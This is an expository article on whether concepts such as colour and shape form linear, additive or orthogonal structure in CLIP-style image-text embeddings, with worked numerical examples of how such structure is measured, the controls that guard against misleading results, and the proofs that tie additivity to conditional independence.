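# Linear Representations of Visual Concepts in Vision-Language Model Embeddings

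## Contrastive image-text models and the meanings of "linear"

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors, usually of 500 to 1,300 numbers. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, made the approach popular, and Google DeepMind's SigLIP is CLIP's best-known successor. People use these models to search image collections, classify pictures without labelled examples, and supply the visual input of multimodal chatbots.

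An embedding is the single vector that an encoder outputs for an image or a text. A concept is a property that varies from picture to picture, such as colour, and a value is one setting of it, such as red. Many researchers have asked whether concepts correspond to fixed directions or planes in the space of embeddings. If they do, simple arithmetic should be enough to read a concept's value from an embedding or to change that value. Researchers call this idea "linear representation", but they use the term to mean several different things.

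### How training shapes the space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch on 400 million images with accompanying text that they gathered from the internet. The model projects each encoder's output linearly into a shared space and scales the result to length one. For vectors of length one, the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

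One training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, about a billion numbers, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j. The model's probability that text j goes with image i is

p(text j | image i) = exp(t · s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(t · s(i, k)),

where k runs over all texts in the batch and t is a scale factor that training adjusts. This formula is the softmax. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true text, averaged over images. A mirror-image term asks which image goes with each text, and the total is the mean of the two. Radford and colleagues capped t at 100. At that cap, a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 150, so differences between embeddings that look negligible can settle the answer.

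SigLIP drops the competition within the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every combination of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question, with

p(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t · s(i, j) + b))).

They start t at 10 and the bias b at −10, so an unrelated pair with similarity 0 begins with a match probability of about 0.00005, close to the true share of matches in a large batch. In their comparisons, the sigmoid loss clearly beat the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed as batches grew.

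Both losses depend on the embeddings only through dot products between images and texts. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves either loss unchanged, so neither loss ties a concept to any single coordinate, and researchers therefore look for directions and planes instead.

### Captions as classifiers

To classify an image without training examples, a user embeds one caption per class, such as "a photo of a square" and "a photo of a circle", and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image. This zero-shot classification is linear because each caption embedding serves as a text probe, the weight vector of a linear classifier. The boundary between "square" and "circle" is where their scores are equal, so the choice between them depends only on the difference between the two caption embeddings.

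The wording of the caption affects classification accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 object classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before the class name, and 3.5 more by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates. Their best model reached 76.2%. Some templates mention a big object and others a small one, so averaging cancels out the effect of the surrounding words while keeping that of the class name. Estimates of concept directions rely on the same kind of averaging.

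The alternative to a text probe is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of labelled images. On most of the datasets Radford and colleagues tried, text probes trailed fully trained linear probes by 10 to 25 points. The embeddings evidently hold more linearly readable information than captions pick out, so a failed text probe does not show that the concept is missing.

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, put the two kinds of probe on one scale. They model the images of a class as scattered around an unknown mean with variance σ², and the class name as a noisy observation of the same mean with variance τ². The best estimate of the mean from n labelled images is then

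(n · image average + κ · text embedding) / (n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ².

The formula gives a class name the same weight as κ labelled images. With no images it reduces to the text probe, and with many images the text has little effect. Measured values of κ for contrastive encoders are 4 to 8, which is consistent with the earlier finding by Radford and colleagues that CLIP's text probes match, on average, linear probes trained on four images per class.

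Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. Researchers call this offset the modality gap, and *BiCLIP* (2026) describes it in both CLIP and SigLIP. Before fitting their probes, Bensaid and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean text embedding from each text embedding.

### From an image to one vector

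A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. The common size ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through 12 layers, where an operation called attention mixes information between patches. CLIP's vision transformers add one more vector, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. A linear projection then reduces the final class token from 768 numbers to an embedding of 512. The projection discards some directions, so a linear probe may find a concept in the class token but not in the embedding.

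A residual network, or ResNet, is an older convolutional design that ends in a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. The standard version averages these vectors. Radford and colleagues replaced this averaging step with attention pooling, in which the network computes a query vector from the average, uses it to weight each region, and combines the region vectors by those weights before the projection.

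Designers have not settled on one way of pooling. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) reports that replacing the class token with plain averaging gains about 1.5 points on ImageNet. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) both use attention pooling on a vision transformer, and the smaller Perception Encoder models keep the class token as an extra input. TIPSv2, a Google DeepMind model family (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), builds on a design with two class tokens, one for web captions and one for synthetic captions, so each image has two global embeddings.

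| Encoder | Pooling | Length of embedding |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | attention pooling | 1,024 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | attention pooling | 512 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | attention pooling | 640 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 | class token | 512 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | class token | 768 |
| Perception Encoder B and L | attention pooling with class token | 1,024 |
| Perception Encoder G | attention pooling | 1,280 |

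Researchers in 2026 have many encoders to choose from. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, connected 70 vision encoders to each of three small language models. Of the 70, 43 came from five families trained with text: CLIP, MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. SigLIP 2 and the MetaCLIP families took most of the top places, though OpenAI's 2021 ViT-L/14 ranked 25th among the 210 pairings. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) also tests the 18-billion-parameter EVA-CLIP. Encoders have improved greatly since 2021, even at equal size. Bensaid and colleagues measured an average zero-shot accuracy over eleven datasets of 79.7% for the ViT-B/16 Perception Encoder, against 65.3% for CLIP's ViT-B/16.

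Some newer encoders are not trained with a contrastive loss alone. Tschannen and colleagues train SigLIP 2 with both the sigmoid loss and a captioning loss, and for the last fifth of training they add two losses that compare different views of the same image. An argument that derives embedding geometry from the contrastive loss alone therefore fits CLIP and the first SigLIP better than SigLIP 2.

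### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than these models. The word-embedding methods word2vec and GloVe gave every word one fixed vector, and researchers noticed that the difference between two vectors was often similar for pairs of words related in the same way. The step from male to female, for example, seemed to be roughly the same vector for different words, so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) points out that such analogies hold only roughly and that critics have documented their limits.

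It was not obvious that anything similar would hold in CLIP. Its text encoder has no fixed output vector for "red", because it reads a whole caption and every word can affect the result. The general conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) traces it to work by Mikolov and colleagues (2013) on word vectors and by Elhage and colleagues (2022), and also cites work by Park and colleagues (2023) on the same hypothesis in large language models.

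### Five claims under one name

Researchers attach the word "linear" to at least five claims. Pictures that show one shape in one colour are enough to tell them apart.

The weakest claim is linear readout, meaning that a linear probe can recover the value of the concept. Uselis and colleagues require the probe to name the right shape and colour for every combination, including combinations absent from its training data. Testing on unseen combinations matters because a linear classifier in 512 dimensions can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of 513 points in general position. A perfect score on a few hundred images that the probe has already seen is therefore no evidence for this claim.

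A constant shift is a stronger condition than linear readout. Changing blue to red must move the embedding by the same vector whether the picture shows a square or a circle, as in the word analogies. Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates, with the blue square at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (0, 1) and the red circle at (3, 2). The first coordinate separates the shapes and the second separates the colours, so a linear probe can classify each concept perfectly. But changing the colour from blue to red moves the square by (0, 1) and the circle by (2, 2).

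Additive decomposition says that each embedding is the overall mean plus one vector per concept:

embedding(red square) = mean + u(red) + u(square).

The vectors u are factor vectors, which Trager and colleagues call "ideal words". They prove that a full grid of combinations has an additive decomposition exactly when each change of value shifts the embedding by the same vector, whatever the other values are. If this holds, 30 factor vectors and a mean describe all 1,000 combinations of ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions. Trager and colleagues also give a case where additivity should hold less well. In a set of captions that crosses "blue", "red" and "green" with "bike" and "house", the phrase "green house" has a meaning of its own that adding a general "green" vector to a general "house" vector would not capture.

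Cross-concept orthogonality also requires that changing the colour move the embedding at right angles to any movement caused by changing the shape. Additivity alone does not ensure this. For example, if the blue square is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (1, 1) and the red circle at (2, 1), both shifts are constant, but they meet at 45 degrees. Measuring "circleness" along the step from square to circle would then give the red square and the blue circle the same score.

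That example works only because its four points have different lengths. If a, a + p, a + q and a + p + q all have length one, then adding the squared lengths of the first and last and subtracting those of the middle two gives 2 p·q = 0, so the shifts p and q must be orthogonal. Exact additivity on normalised embeddings therefore implies orthogonality. Real embeddings are only approximately additive. When the shifts are short compared with the embedding, a small deviation from the exact sum allows the angle between the shifts to be far from 90 degrees, so researchers have to measure both additivity and orthogonality.

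The fifth claim is that each embedding is approximately a sparse sum, meaning a combination of a few directions, or atoms, from a large dictionary. The dictionary may hold many more atoms than the space has dimensions, in which case they can't all be at right angles to one another. This approach doesn't require listing the concepts beforehand or finding pictures of every combination. An additive decomposition is a sparse sum with one factor vector per concept, but not every sparse sum is an additive decomposition, since a dictionary could contain a single atom for "red square" and none for "red".

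### Why two values make a line and three make a plane

An additive decomposition is not unique, because adding any vector to all the shape vectors and subtracting it from all the colour vectors leaves every sum the same. Trager and colleagues make it unique by requiring the factor vectors of each concept to sum to zero.

For a concept with two values, this gives u(red) + u(blue) = 0. The two vectors are opposites, so they lie on one line, which can be called the red-blue direction. With three shapes, the condition is u(circle) + u(square) + u(triangle) = 0. Any two of the vectors determine the third, so all three lie in a plane. If the shapes are equally distinct from one another, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. Three values such as small, medium and large could also fall on a single line. In general, n values span at most n − 1 dimensions.

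The direction for "square" therefore depends on which shapes are in the set. Its factor vector points from the average of those shapes towards the squares, so adding stars changes the vector.

Trager and colleagues show that additive embeddings span at most 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1) dimensions, where nᵢ is the number of values of concept i. For ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions, the embeddings of all thousand combinations would span at most 28 dimensions. A thousand arbitrary vectors would span all 512 dimensions of a ViT-B/16 embedding, so additivity is a strong claim that measurement could easily refute.

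## How linear structure in an embedding is measured

Each of the five claims needs its own measurement, and an example with six invented embeddings shows how much the results can differ. Suppose an encoder outputs four numbers for each image, and there is one image for each combination of three shapes and two colours. To keep the arithmetic short, these embeddings are not scaled to length one.

| | Red | Blue |
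|---|---|---|
| Circle | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1, −1) |
| Square | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| Triangle | (−1, −1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, −1, 0) |

### Averaging and the additive fit

To estimate the factor vector of a value, average the embeddings of all images that share it and subtract the overall mean:

u(red) = average of the red images − average of all images.

The six embeddings sum to zero, so the overall mean is zero. The shape vectors are u(circle) = (2, 0, 0, 0), u(square) = (−1, 1, 0, 0) and u(triangle) = (−1, −1, 0, 0). The colour vectors are u(red) = (0, 0, 1, 0) and u(blue) = (0, 0, −1, 0). The shape vectors span the plane of the first two coordinates, and the colour vectors span a line along the third, at right angles to that plane. The fourth coordinate is 1 for the red circle, −1 for the red square and 0 for the red triangle, but it averages out, so it is 0 in all five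 vectors.

Trager and colleagues prove that, on a full grid, these averages give the additive decomposition with the smallest total squared error. Their proof also covers weighted averages, so a researcher estimating "green" can give less weight to an odd context such as "green house".

The additive fit is the share of the variance that the decomposition explains:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖embedding − mean − its factor vectors‖² / Σ ‖embedding − mean‖².

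For the red circle, the decomposition predicts (2, 0, 1, 0), which is off by 1 in the fourth coordinate. The predictions for both circles and both squares are off by 1, and those for the triangles are exact, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared lengths of the six embeddings add up to 26, so R² is 22/26, or about 0.85. On a complete grid, the total splits into parts without overlap. Shape accounts for 16 of the 26, colour for 6, and the interaction, meaning the effect of particular combinations of shape and colour, for the remaining 4.

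An R² of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because the average for six random vectors is 0.6. Apart from the mean, the additive model has (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 3 free vectors, while six points can vary around their mean in 5 independent ways, so the expected R² is 3/5. For N combinations of random vectors, the expected R² is Σ(nᵢ − 1)/(N − 1), where nᵢ is the number of values of concept i. For a grid of ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions, it is only 27/999, or about 0.03, so an R² from a small grid is not comparable with one from a large grid.

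### Angles between shifts

The direct test of the constant-shift claim is to compare the shifts that the same change produces in different objects. Changing blue to red shifts the circle's embedding by (0, 0, 2, 2), the square's by (0, 0, 2, −2) and the triangle's by (0, 0, 2, 0). The cosine between the circle's and square's shifts is (4 − 4)/8 = 0, so they are at right angles even though the additive fit is 0.85. Adding the average shift, (0, 0, 2, 0), to the blue circle's embedding gives (2, 0, 1, −1), which is 2 units from the red circle's embedding, a distance equal to the length of the average shift.

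Uselis and colleagues compute a different set of cosines. They take the factor vectors, which are already averages over contexts, and calculate

similarity(i, j) = average of |cos(u(a), u(b))| over values a of concept i and b of concept j.

When i and j differ, the formula compares two concepts, and a result near 0 supports cross-concept orthogonality. In the example, all six shape-colour pairs have a cosine of exactly 0. When i and j are the same, the formula compares different values of one concept. The three shape pairs have cosines of −0.71, −0.71 and 0. Their average absolute value is 0.47, compared with 1 for colour.

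The within-concept score is easy to misread, partly because it depends on how many values a concept has. Centring makes the two colour vectors exact opposites, so any concept with two values scores 1 in any encoder. If n values are equally distinct, the score is 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three values and 0.11 for ten. A score well above that level means that the values lie close to one line, but the shift can still differ between contexts. In this example, colour scores 1 even though the colour shift for circles is at right angles to the one for squares. Centring alone also tends to make the within-concept score higher than the cross-concept score, and Uselis and colleagues found the same ordering in an untrained encoder.

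A cosine also has to be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, but that figure assumes that embeddings vary equally in all directions. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes unrelated directions look alike. A fairer baseline uses random directions with the same covariance as the data. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) shows that this baseline can become useless in language models. In OLMo-3, 95% of the cosines between such random directions fell below 0.26, but in a Qwen model the 95th percentile was 0.995, so even a cosine of 0.99 there would not be evidence that two directions are related.

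### How many dimensions a concept takes

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Uselis and colleagues apply it to the factor vectors of one concept at a time and count the components needed to explain 95% of the vectors' variance. Colour needs one component, while shape needs two because its first component explains only 75% of the variance and its second explains the other 25%.

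The count can't exceed n − 1, so a low count is informative only for a concept with many values. If ten sizes need just one component, they lie close to a straight line, which the method doesn't guarantee. The count also depends on the threshold. At 75%, shape would need only one component too. Because the count is computed from averages, it doesn't measure the fourth coordinate, which contains the context-dependent part of colour.

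### Probes tested on unseen combinations

A linear probe that uses only the third coordinate classifies colour correctly in all six images, even though the shift is not constant. Uselis and colleagues construct further cases with two concepts in three dimensions, where probes classify every combination correctly while R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83. A probe is correct whenever the embedding falls on the right side of a boundary, so the embedding can vary considerably on that side without changing the answer.

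The fourth coordinate separates the red circle and blue square from the blue circle and red square just as well. Most people would not call that grouping a concept, so accuracy on familiar combinations is weak evidence that a concept has its own direction.

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in brain recordings. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained linear decoders on some experimental conditions and tested them on others. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain the idea with an example in which a decoder is trained to tell circles from triangles on red stimuli only, then tested on blue ones. It succeeds if the step from circle to triangle has roughly the same direction in both colours.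 Their experiment had eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. In one monkey, they could decode almost all 35 divisions while the cue was on the screen, including the one for the rule the monkey had to follow. But a decoder for the rule trained on some conditions performed at chance on the others.

The six embeddings behave similarly. The widest-margin probe that separates the red circle from the blue one has weights (0, 0, 1, 1). It classifies the triangles correctly but gives the red and blue squares the same score of exactly 0, so it can't separate them. When trained on both circles and triangles, the widest-margin probe has weights (0, 0, 1, 0) and classifies the squares correctly. The outcome therefore depends on which combinations the experimenter withholds. Uselis and colleagues train on a random 10% of the combinations and test on a different 10%. In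 a grid of many thousands of combinations, the training set includes every value in many contexts, which makes this an easier test than training in only one context.

### Centring, projection and whitening

Researchers usually transform the embeddings before they measure anything, and the transformation can change the result as much as a change of model would.

Mean-centring is the least controversial step. Adding a fifth coordinate of 10 to each of the six embeddings imitates the large component that all of an encoder's image embeddings share. The average red embedding then has a cosine of 0.98 with both the average blue embedding and the average circle embedding. Subtracting the mean returns these cosines to −1 and 0, respectively. Without centring in the denominator of R², the additive fit's R² would rise from 0.85 to 0.99, because predicting the constant would count as success. Shifts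 need no centring because they are differences, so the constant cancels.

Projection removes information unrelated to the labelled concepts. A photograph's embedding also reflects lighting, style and background, and this variation lowers R² even if the concepts are perfectly additive. Uselis and colleagues therefore train one linear probe per concept value and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the span of the probes' weight vectors. In the example, the widest-margin probes for shape and colour use the first three coordinates, so projection deletes the fourth. R² becomes 1, and the colour shifts become identical for all shapes. The projected score measures only whether the part of the embedding that these probes use is additive, so it can miss an interaction completely.

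Whitening rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, which prevents one strong concept from dominating R². If the first coordinate of the six embeddings were ten times larger, R² would be 0.997, even though the interaction would be unchanged. Uselis and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the embedding contains no information about the second concept and R² is still 0.991. Whitening lowers it to 0.564. Even this value is easy to misread, because one of the two dimensions fits almost perfectly and contributes nearly 0.5 by itself.

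| Treatment of the six embeddings | Additive fit (R²) | Cosine between the colour shifts of circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0 |
| First coordinate times ten | 0.997 | 0 |
| Whitening, with or without that stretch | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| Projection onto the probe span | 1 | 1 |

Whitening fails when there are fewer images than dimensions. For example, six embeddings in 512 dimensions normally vary around their mean in only five directions. Whitening then makes all six equally distant from one another, and R² is exactly 0.6 regardless of the encoder. Projecting first avoids this by reducing the number of dimensions, if the grid is large. Uselis and colleagues project and then whiten to compute R², but they compute cosines in the original space, so their two scores for a model come from different versions of its embeddings.

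There is no single right way to preprocess the embeddings. An embedding set that is exactly additive stays additive under any linear map, but the map may change the angles and, if the fit is imperfect, the R². Trager and colleagues point out that stretching the text embeddings along one direction and shrinking the image embeddings along it by the same factor changes the angles within each set but leaves every matching probability the same. Because embeddings are scaled to length one, there is some reason to treat the original angles as the natural ones. Still, a finding that holds both with and without whitening is much safer than one that depends on that choice.

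### Shuffled labels and untrained encoders

A probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as one of several machine learning equivalents of a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, but they had not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

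The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, which shows how well the same method does when the labels have no connection with the images. In the example, swapping red and blue within some of the shapes gives three other ways to divide the images into two colours, with additive fits of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.64. The true colours fit best, at 0.85, but a random labelling would rank first out of four a quarter of the time. Most of the 0.85 remains with the wrong labels, so little of it comes from colour.

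For concepts that vary smoothly, shuffling is too easy a test. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports this for networks that solve physical equations, where every concept tested passed by a wide margin because shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbouring points. The position of an object in a picture also varies smoothly. Moving a square by one pixel hardly changes the image, so almost any function of the image will preserve some of the order of the positions.

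The untrained baseline is a stricter control. The experimenter repeats the whole analysis on the same images, including training new probes, using the same architecture with random weights. An untrained encoder still computes its output from the pixels, and pictures that share a colour share many pixel values, so concepts may be readable before the encoder is trained. *PhysSAE* uses several such networks and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of their scores, which guards against relying on one unrepresentative set of random weights.

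An untrained encoder can score much higher than random vectors on tests of linear structure. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) reconstructed embeddings of two-object images by adding one vector per object. R² was 0.01 for random vectors, 0.47 for an untrained image encoder and 0.75 for CLIP. Linear probes for single concepts were 76% accurate on the untrained encoder and 94% accurate on CLIP. More than half of CLIP's R² was available without training, so only the remaining 0.28 is evidence of something CLIP learned.

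Errors from different encoders also have to be compared relative to the distances between each encoder's embeddings. Trager and colleagues measured the average squared error of the additive decomposition for captions that pair an adjective with a noun. The error was 0.23 for CLIP's text encoder and 0.04 for an untrained one. But the untrained encoder's embeddings were also much closer together, with an average squared distance of 0.10 between pairs, compared with 0.78 for the trained encoder. Divided by that distance, the error is larger for the untrained encoder, at 0.40 compared with 0.29.

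*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other baselines. Randomising a single block of layers can show where in the model a structure appears, and using partly trained checkpoints can show when it appears during training.

### Concepts that occur together

Averaging works because every colour appears with every shape equally often. Without the blue circle in the example, the average blue embedding comes from only a square and a triangle, and the difference between the red and blue averages changes from (0, 0, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 2, −0.5). The first coordinate is unrelated to colour, but it is now nonzero because the red images include a circle and the blue ones do not. The "red" direction therefore points partly towards circles. Such correlations are common in photographs, where bananas are mostly yellow and snow is mostly white.

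Fitting all the factor vectors at once by least squares removes the leak from shape, because it estimates each colour with shape held fixed. On the remaining five embeddings, this gives a red-blue difference of (0, 0, 2, −1). The −1 in the fourth coordinate is the interaction, which no longer averages out because one of the circles is missing. Regression corrects for correlation between concepts, but it can't fill in combinations that are missing from the data.

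Uselis and colleagues used this method on 3,243 images labelled with 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, where many adjective-noun pairs never occur. Least squares has a unique solution, up to centring, if the table of which values occur in each image has rank 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1), where nᵢ is the number of values of concept i. Their table had the required rank of 159. If the only images were a red circle, a blue square and a blue triangle, the rank would be 3 instead of the required 4, and no calculation could separate "red" from "circle". A colour probe trained on those three images could also reach perfect accuracy by detecting circles, which testing it on a blue circle would reveal.

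### What a plot leaves out

Researchers often show linear structure by projecting embeddings onto their first three principal components. Trager and colleagues chose sets of six or eight captions for these plots because, if the embeddings of such a set are exactly additive, they fit into three dimensions after centring. Parallel edges and faces in the plot suggest additivity.

The six invented embeddings show how a plot can mislead. The first coordinate has the most variance and the third has the next most. The second and fourth have equal variance, but the plot has room for only one of them. If the second had slightly more variance, the plot would show a triangular prism, with three parallel edges for the change from blue to red. If the fourth had slightly more, the same edges would point in three different directions. Either plot omits about 15% of the variance, and the 15% missing from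 the prism is the entire interaction. A plot should therefore be reported with the share of variance it omits and an R² computed in the full space.

As an untrained baseline, Trager and colleagues passed the same captions through a text encoder with random weights. Captions that combined repeated words, such as three colours with "car" and "house", still formed roughly parallel shapes, but the set "king, queen, man, woman, boy, girl" lost its structure. The trained encoder's parallel shapes for the colour captions therefore mostly reflect overlap in wording, while its structure for the second set is evidence that training taught it something about meaning.

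### Readable and used information

A successful linear probe shows that an embedding contains linearly readable information, but not that anything downstream uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats inferring use from a probe's success as a mismatch between a study's measurements and its claims. Zero-shot classification reads the embedding with a text probe, which may point in a different direction from a trained probe.

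Suppose that the text probe in the example, the embedding of the caption "red" minus that of "blue", is (0, 0, 0, 1). It labels both circles correctly and both squares wrongly, and gives a tie for the triangles. Colour can still be read perfectly from the third coordinate. Removing the colour factor vectors from the image embeddings would not change any of the probe's outputs, because the probe has no weight on that coordinate.

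Since a text probe is linear, a dot product measures how much it uses a factor vector. The dot product of the caption difference with u(red) − u(blue) is how much the average change from blue to red raises the "red" score relative to the "blue" score. Here it is 0. As a related precaution, Uselis and colleagues repeat their additivity measurements with caption embeddings in place of trained probes.

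The corresponding test for a trained probe is to remove a component of the embedding and check what a probe can no longer read. Uselis and colleagues did this with two-object images, subtracting the vectors of each image's own concept values from its CLIP embedding and training new probes on the remainder. Accuracy on single concepts fell from 94% to 5%. When they instead subtracted the vectors of randomly reassigned values, accuracy was 99%, so subtraction alone did not cause the loss. The experiment shows which component holds the information a probe can read. Testing whether matching images to captions relies on the same component requires scoring the altered embeddings against captions.

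## Mathematical arguments for why linear structure should arise

An image encoder is a deep nonlinear network, and nothing in its design obviously favours embeddings that are sums of concept vectors. Two proofs give conditions under which embeddings must take this form. Trager and colleagues start from the probabilities that a contrastive model assigns to captions, and Uselis and colleagues from the ability to recognise unseen combinations of concepts. An example with two shapes and two colours is enough to follow both proofs. The algebra is short, so most of the doubt is about whether the premises hold.

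### Independent concepts and additive captions

Trager and colleagues extend the softmax formula to a joint probability of a caption x and an image y:

log p(x, y) = t · e(x)·v(y) + constant,

where e(x) is the caption's embedding, v(y) is the image's embedding and t is the scale factor. Now take the four captions that combine "red" or "blue" with "square" or "circle". Colour and shape are independent given an image if

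p(red square) · p(blue circle) = p(red circle) · p(blue square),

where each probability is conditional on that image. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The constants cancel, leaving

[e(red square) + e(blue circle) − e(red circle) − e(blue square)] · v = 0.

Suppose this is true for a set of images whose embeddings span the whole space. Only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the sum in brackets, which can be called the interaction vector, must be zero. Rearranging gives

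e(red square) − e(blue square) = e(red circle) − e(blue circle),

which is the constant shift that makes a grid additive. The steps also work in reverse, so caption embeddings are additive exactly when the concepts are independent given any image. The result holds for any number of concepts and values.

Independence given the image is a much weaker condition than independence in the world. Most bananas are yellow, but once a photograph clearly shows the fruit, naming its shape adds nothing to what the photograph shows about its colour. Unequal caption frequencies are not a problem in themselves either. At the ideal optimum of either contrastive loss, the score of a pair is log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] plus a constant, because mismatched captions appear in a batch in proportion to their frequency in the data. Dividing by the caption's frequency, p(x), cancels the advantage that "yellow banana"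 has over "blue banana" because people write it more often.

The theorem is stated for captions, but it also applies to images because the formula is symmetric in the two. If the caption embeddings span the space, a grid of image embeddings is additive exactly when every caption's score is a colour term plus a shape term. The caption "a red square or a blue circle" breaks this rule. It should score high on the red square and the blue circle and low on the red circle and the blue square, but additivity forces the two pairs to have the same total score.

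### When only the ranking is independent

Exact independence is a strict condition, so Trager and colleagues also consider two looser ones.

An image is mode-disentangled if the most likely value of each concept doesn't depend on the values of the others. For example, "red" scores higher than "blue" whether the caption mentions a square or a circle. For such an image, replacing the caption embeddings with their additive approximations doesn't change the model's top-ranked caption. This is because each factor vector is an average over contexts, and a value that scores highest in every context also scores highest on average. The result applies only to the top-ranked caption, and the embeddings may be far from additive.

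Order-disentanglement requires the whole ranking of a concept's values to be the same in every context. With two values per concept, this is the same as mode-disentanglement. If it holds for images that cover every direction on the unit sphere, the caption embeddings must be exactly additive. The shift from blue to red for squares and the shift from blue to red for circles must have a positive dot product with the same image embeddings. Since those embeddings point in every direction, the two shifts must be parallel. The two shifts from square to circle must be parallel for the same reason. The four caption embeddings therefore form a parallelogram, so its opposite sides also have equal length. The only exception is when all four points lie on one line, but then the ranking of the colours would fix the ranking of the shapes.

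Rankings alone can force exact additivity, which is surprising, but this result depends heavily on the assumption about coverage. Real image embeddings occupy a limited region of the sphere. Images for which "red" and "blue" score almost equally determine the angle between two shifts, and where there are no such images, the shifts can differ without changing any ranking.

### Captions that break independence

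The phrase "green house" clearly violates this condition. For a photograph of a glasshouse, the odds of "green house" against "red house" are far higher than the odds of "green bike" against "red bike", so the interaction vector can't be zero. When Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" influenced the meaning of "green". When they instead used the additive approximation, estimated from captions with five colours and four objects, they got green-coloured houses. The approximation discards the phrase's special meaning, so it is useful for generating green-coloured houses but wrong for glasshouses.

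A more common violation occurs when a picture contains both a red square and a blue circle. "Red square" and "blue circle" describe it correctly, but "red circle" and "blue square" don't, so colour and shape are dependent given the image. This is the binding problem, which has its own impossibility arguments.

If independence holds only roughly, the embeddings may be less additive than one would expect. Suppose that for a typical image the two products of probabilities differ by a factor of e. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, the dot product of the interaction vector with the image embedding is then only 0.01. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of a vector with a random unit vector is typically 1/28 of the vector's length, so the interaction vector could still have a length of 0.28. That is about a third of the typical distance between the adjective-noun captions measured by Trager and colleagues,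 which was about 0.88. The interaction vector could be longer still along directions in which images hardly vary. Approximate independence therefore ensures that the captions' similarity scores with images are close to those of an additive set, but it does not ensure that the embeddings themselves are close to additive.

### What generalization to unseen combinations requires

Uselis and colleagues make no assumption about the probabilities of captions. They keep the image encoder fixed and train one linear readout per concept on the embeddings of some combinations. Their theorem assumes three conditions:

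- Divisibility: the readouts can give every combination of answers, so each combination has its own region of the embedding space.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly, including those missing from the set.
- Stability: for any image, readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

Transferability implies divisibility, which they list separately because it leads to the bound on dimensions discussed below.

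With k two-valued concepts, there are 2ᵏ combinations of values. The theorem covers two rules about which training sets are permitted. The first permits every set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, which is the smallest size that guarantees every value of every concept appears. The second permits every set of 1 + k combinations made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With six concepts, a permitted set contains 33 of the 64 combinations under the first rule and 7 under the second. With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations.

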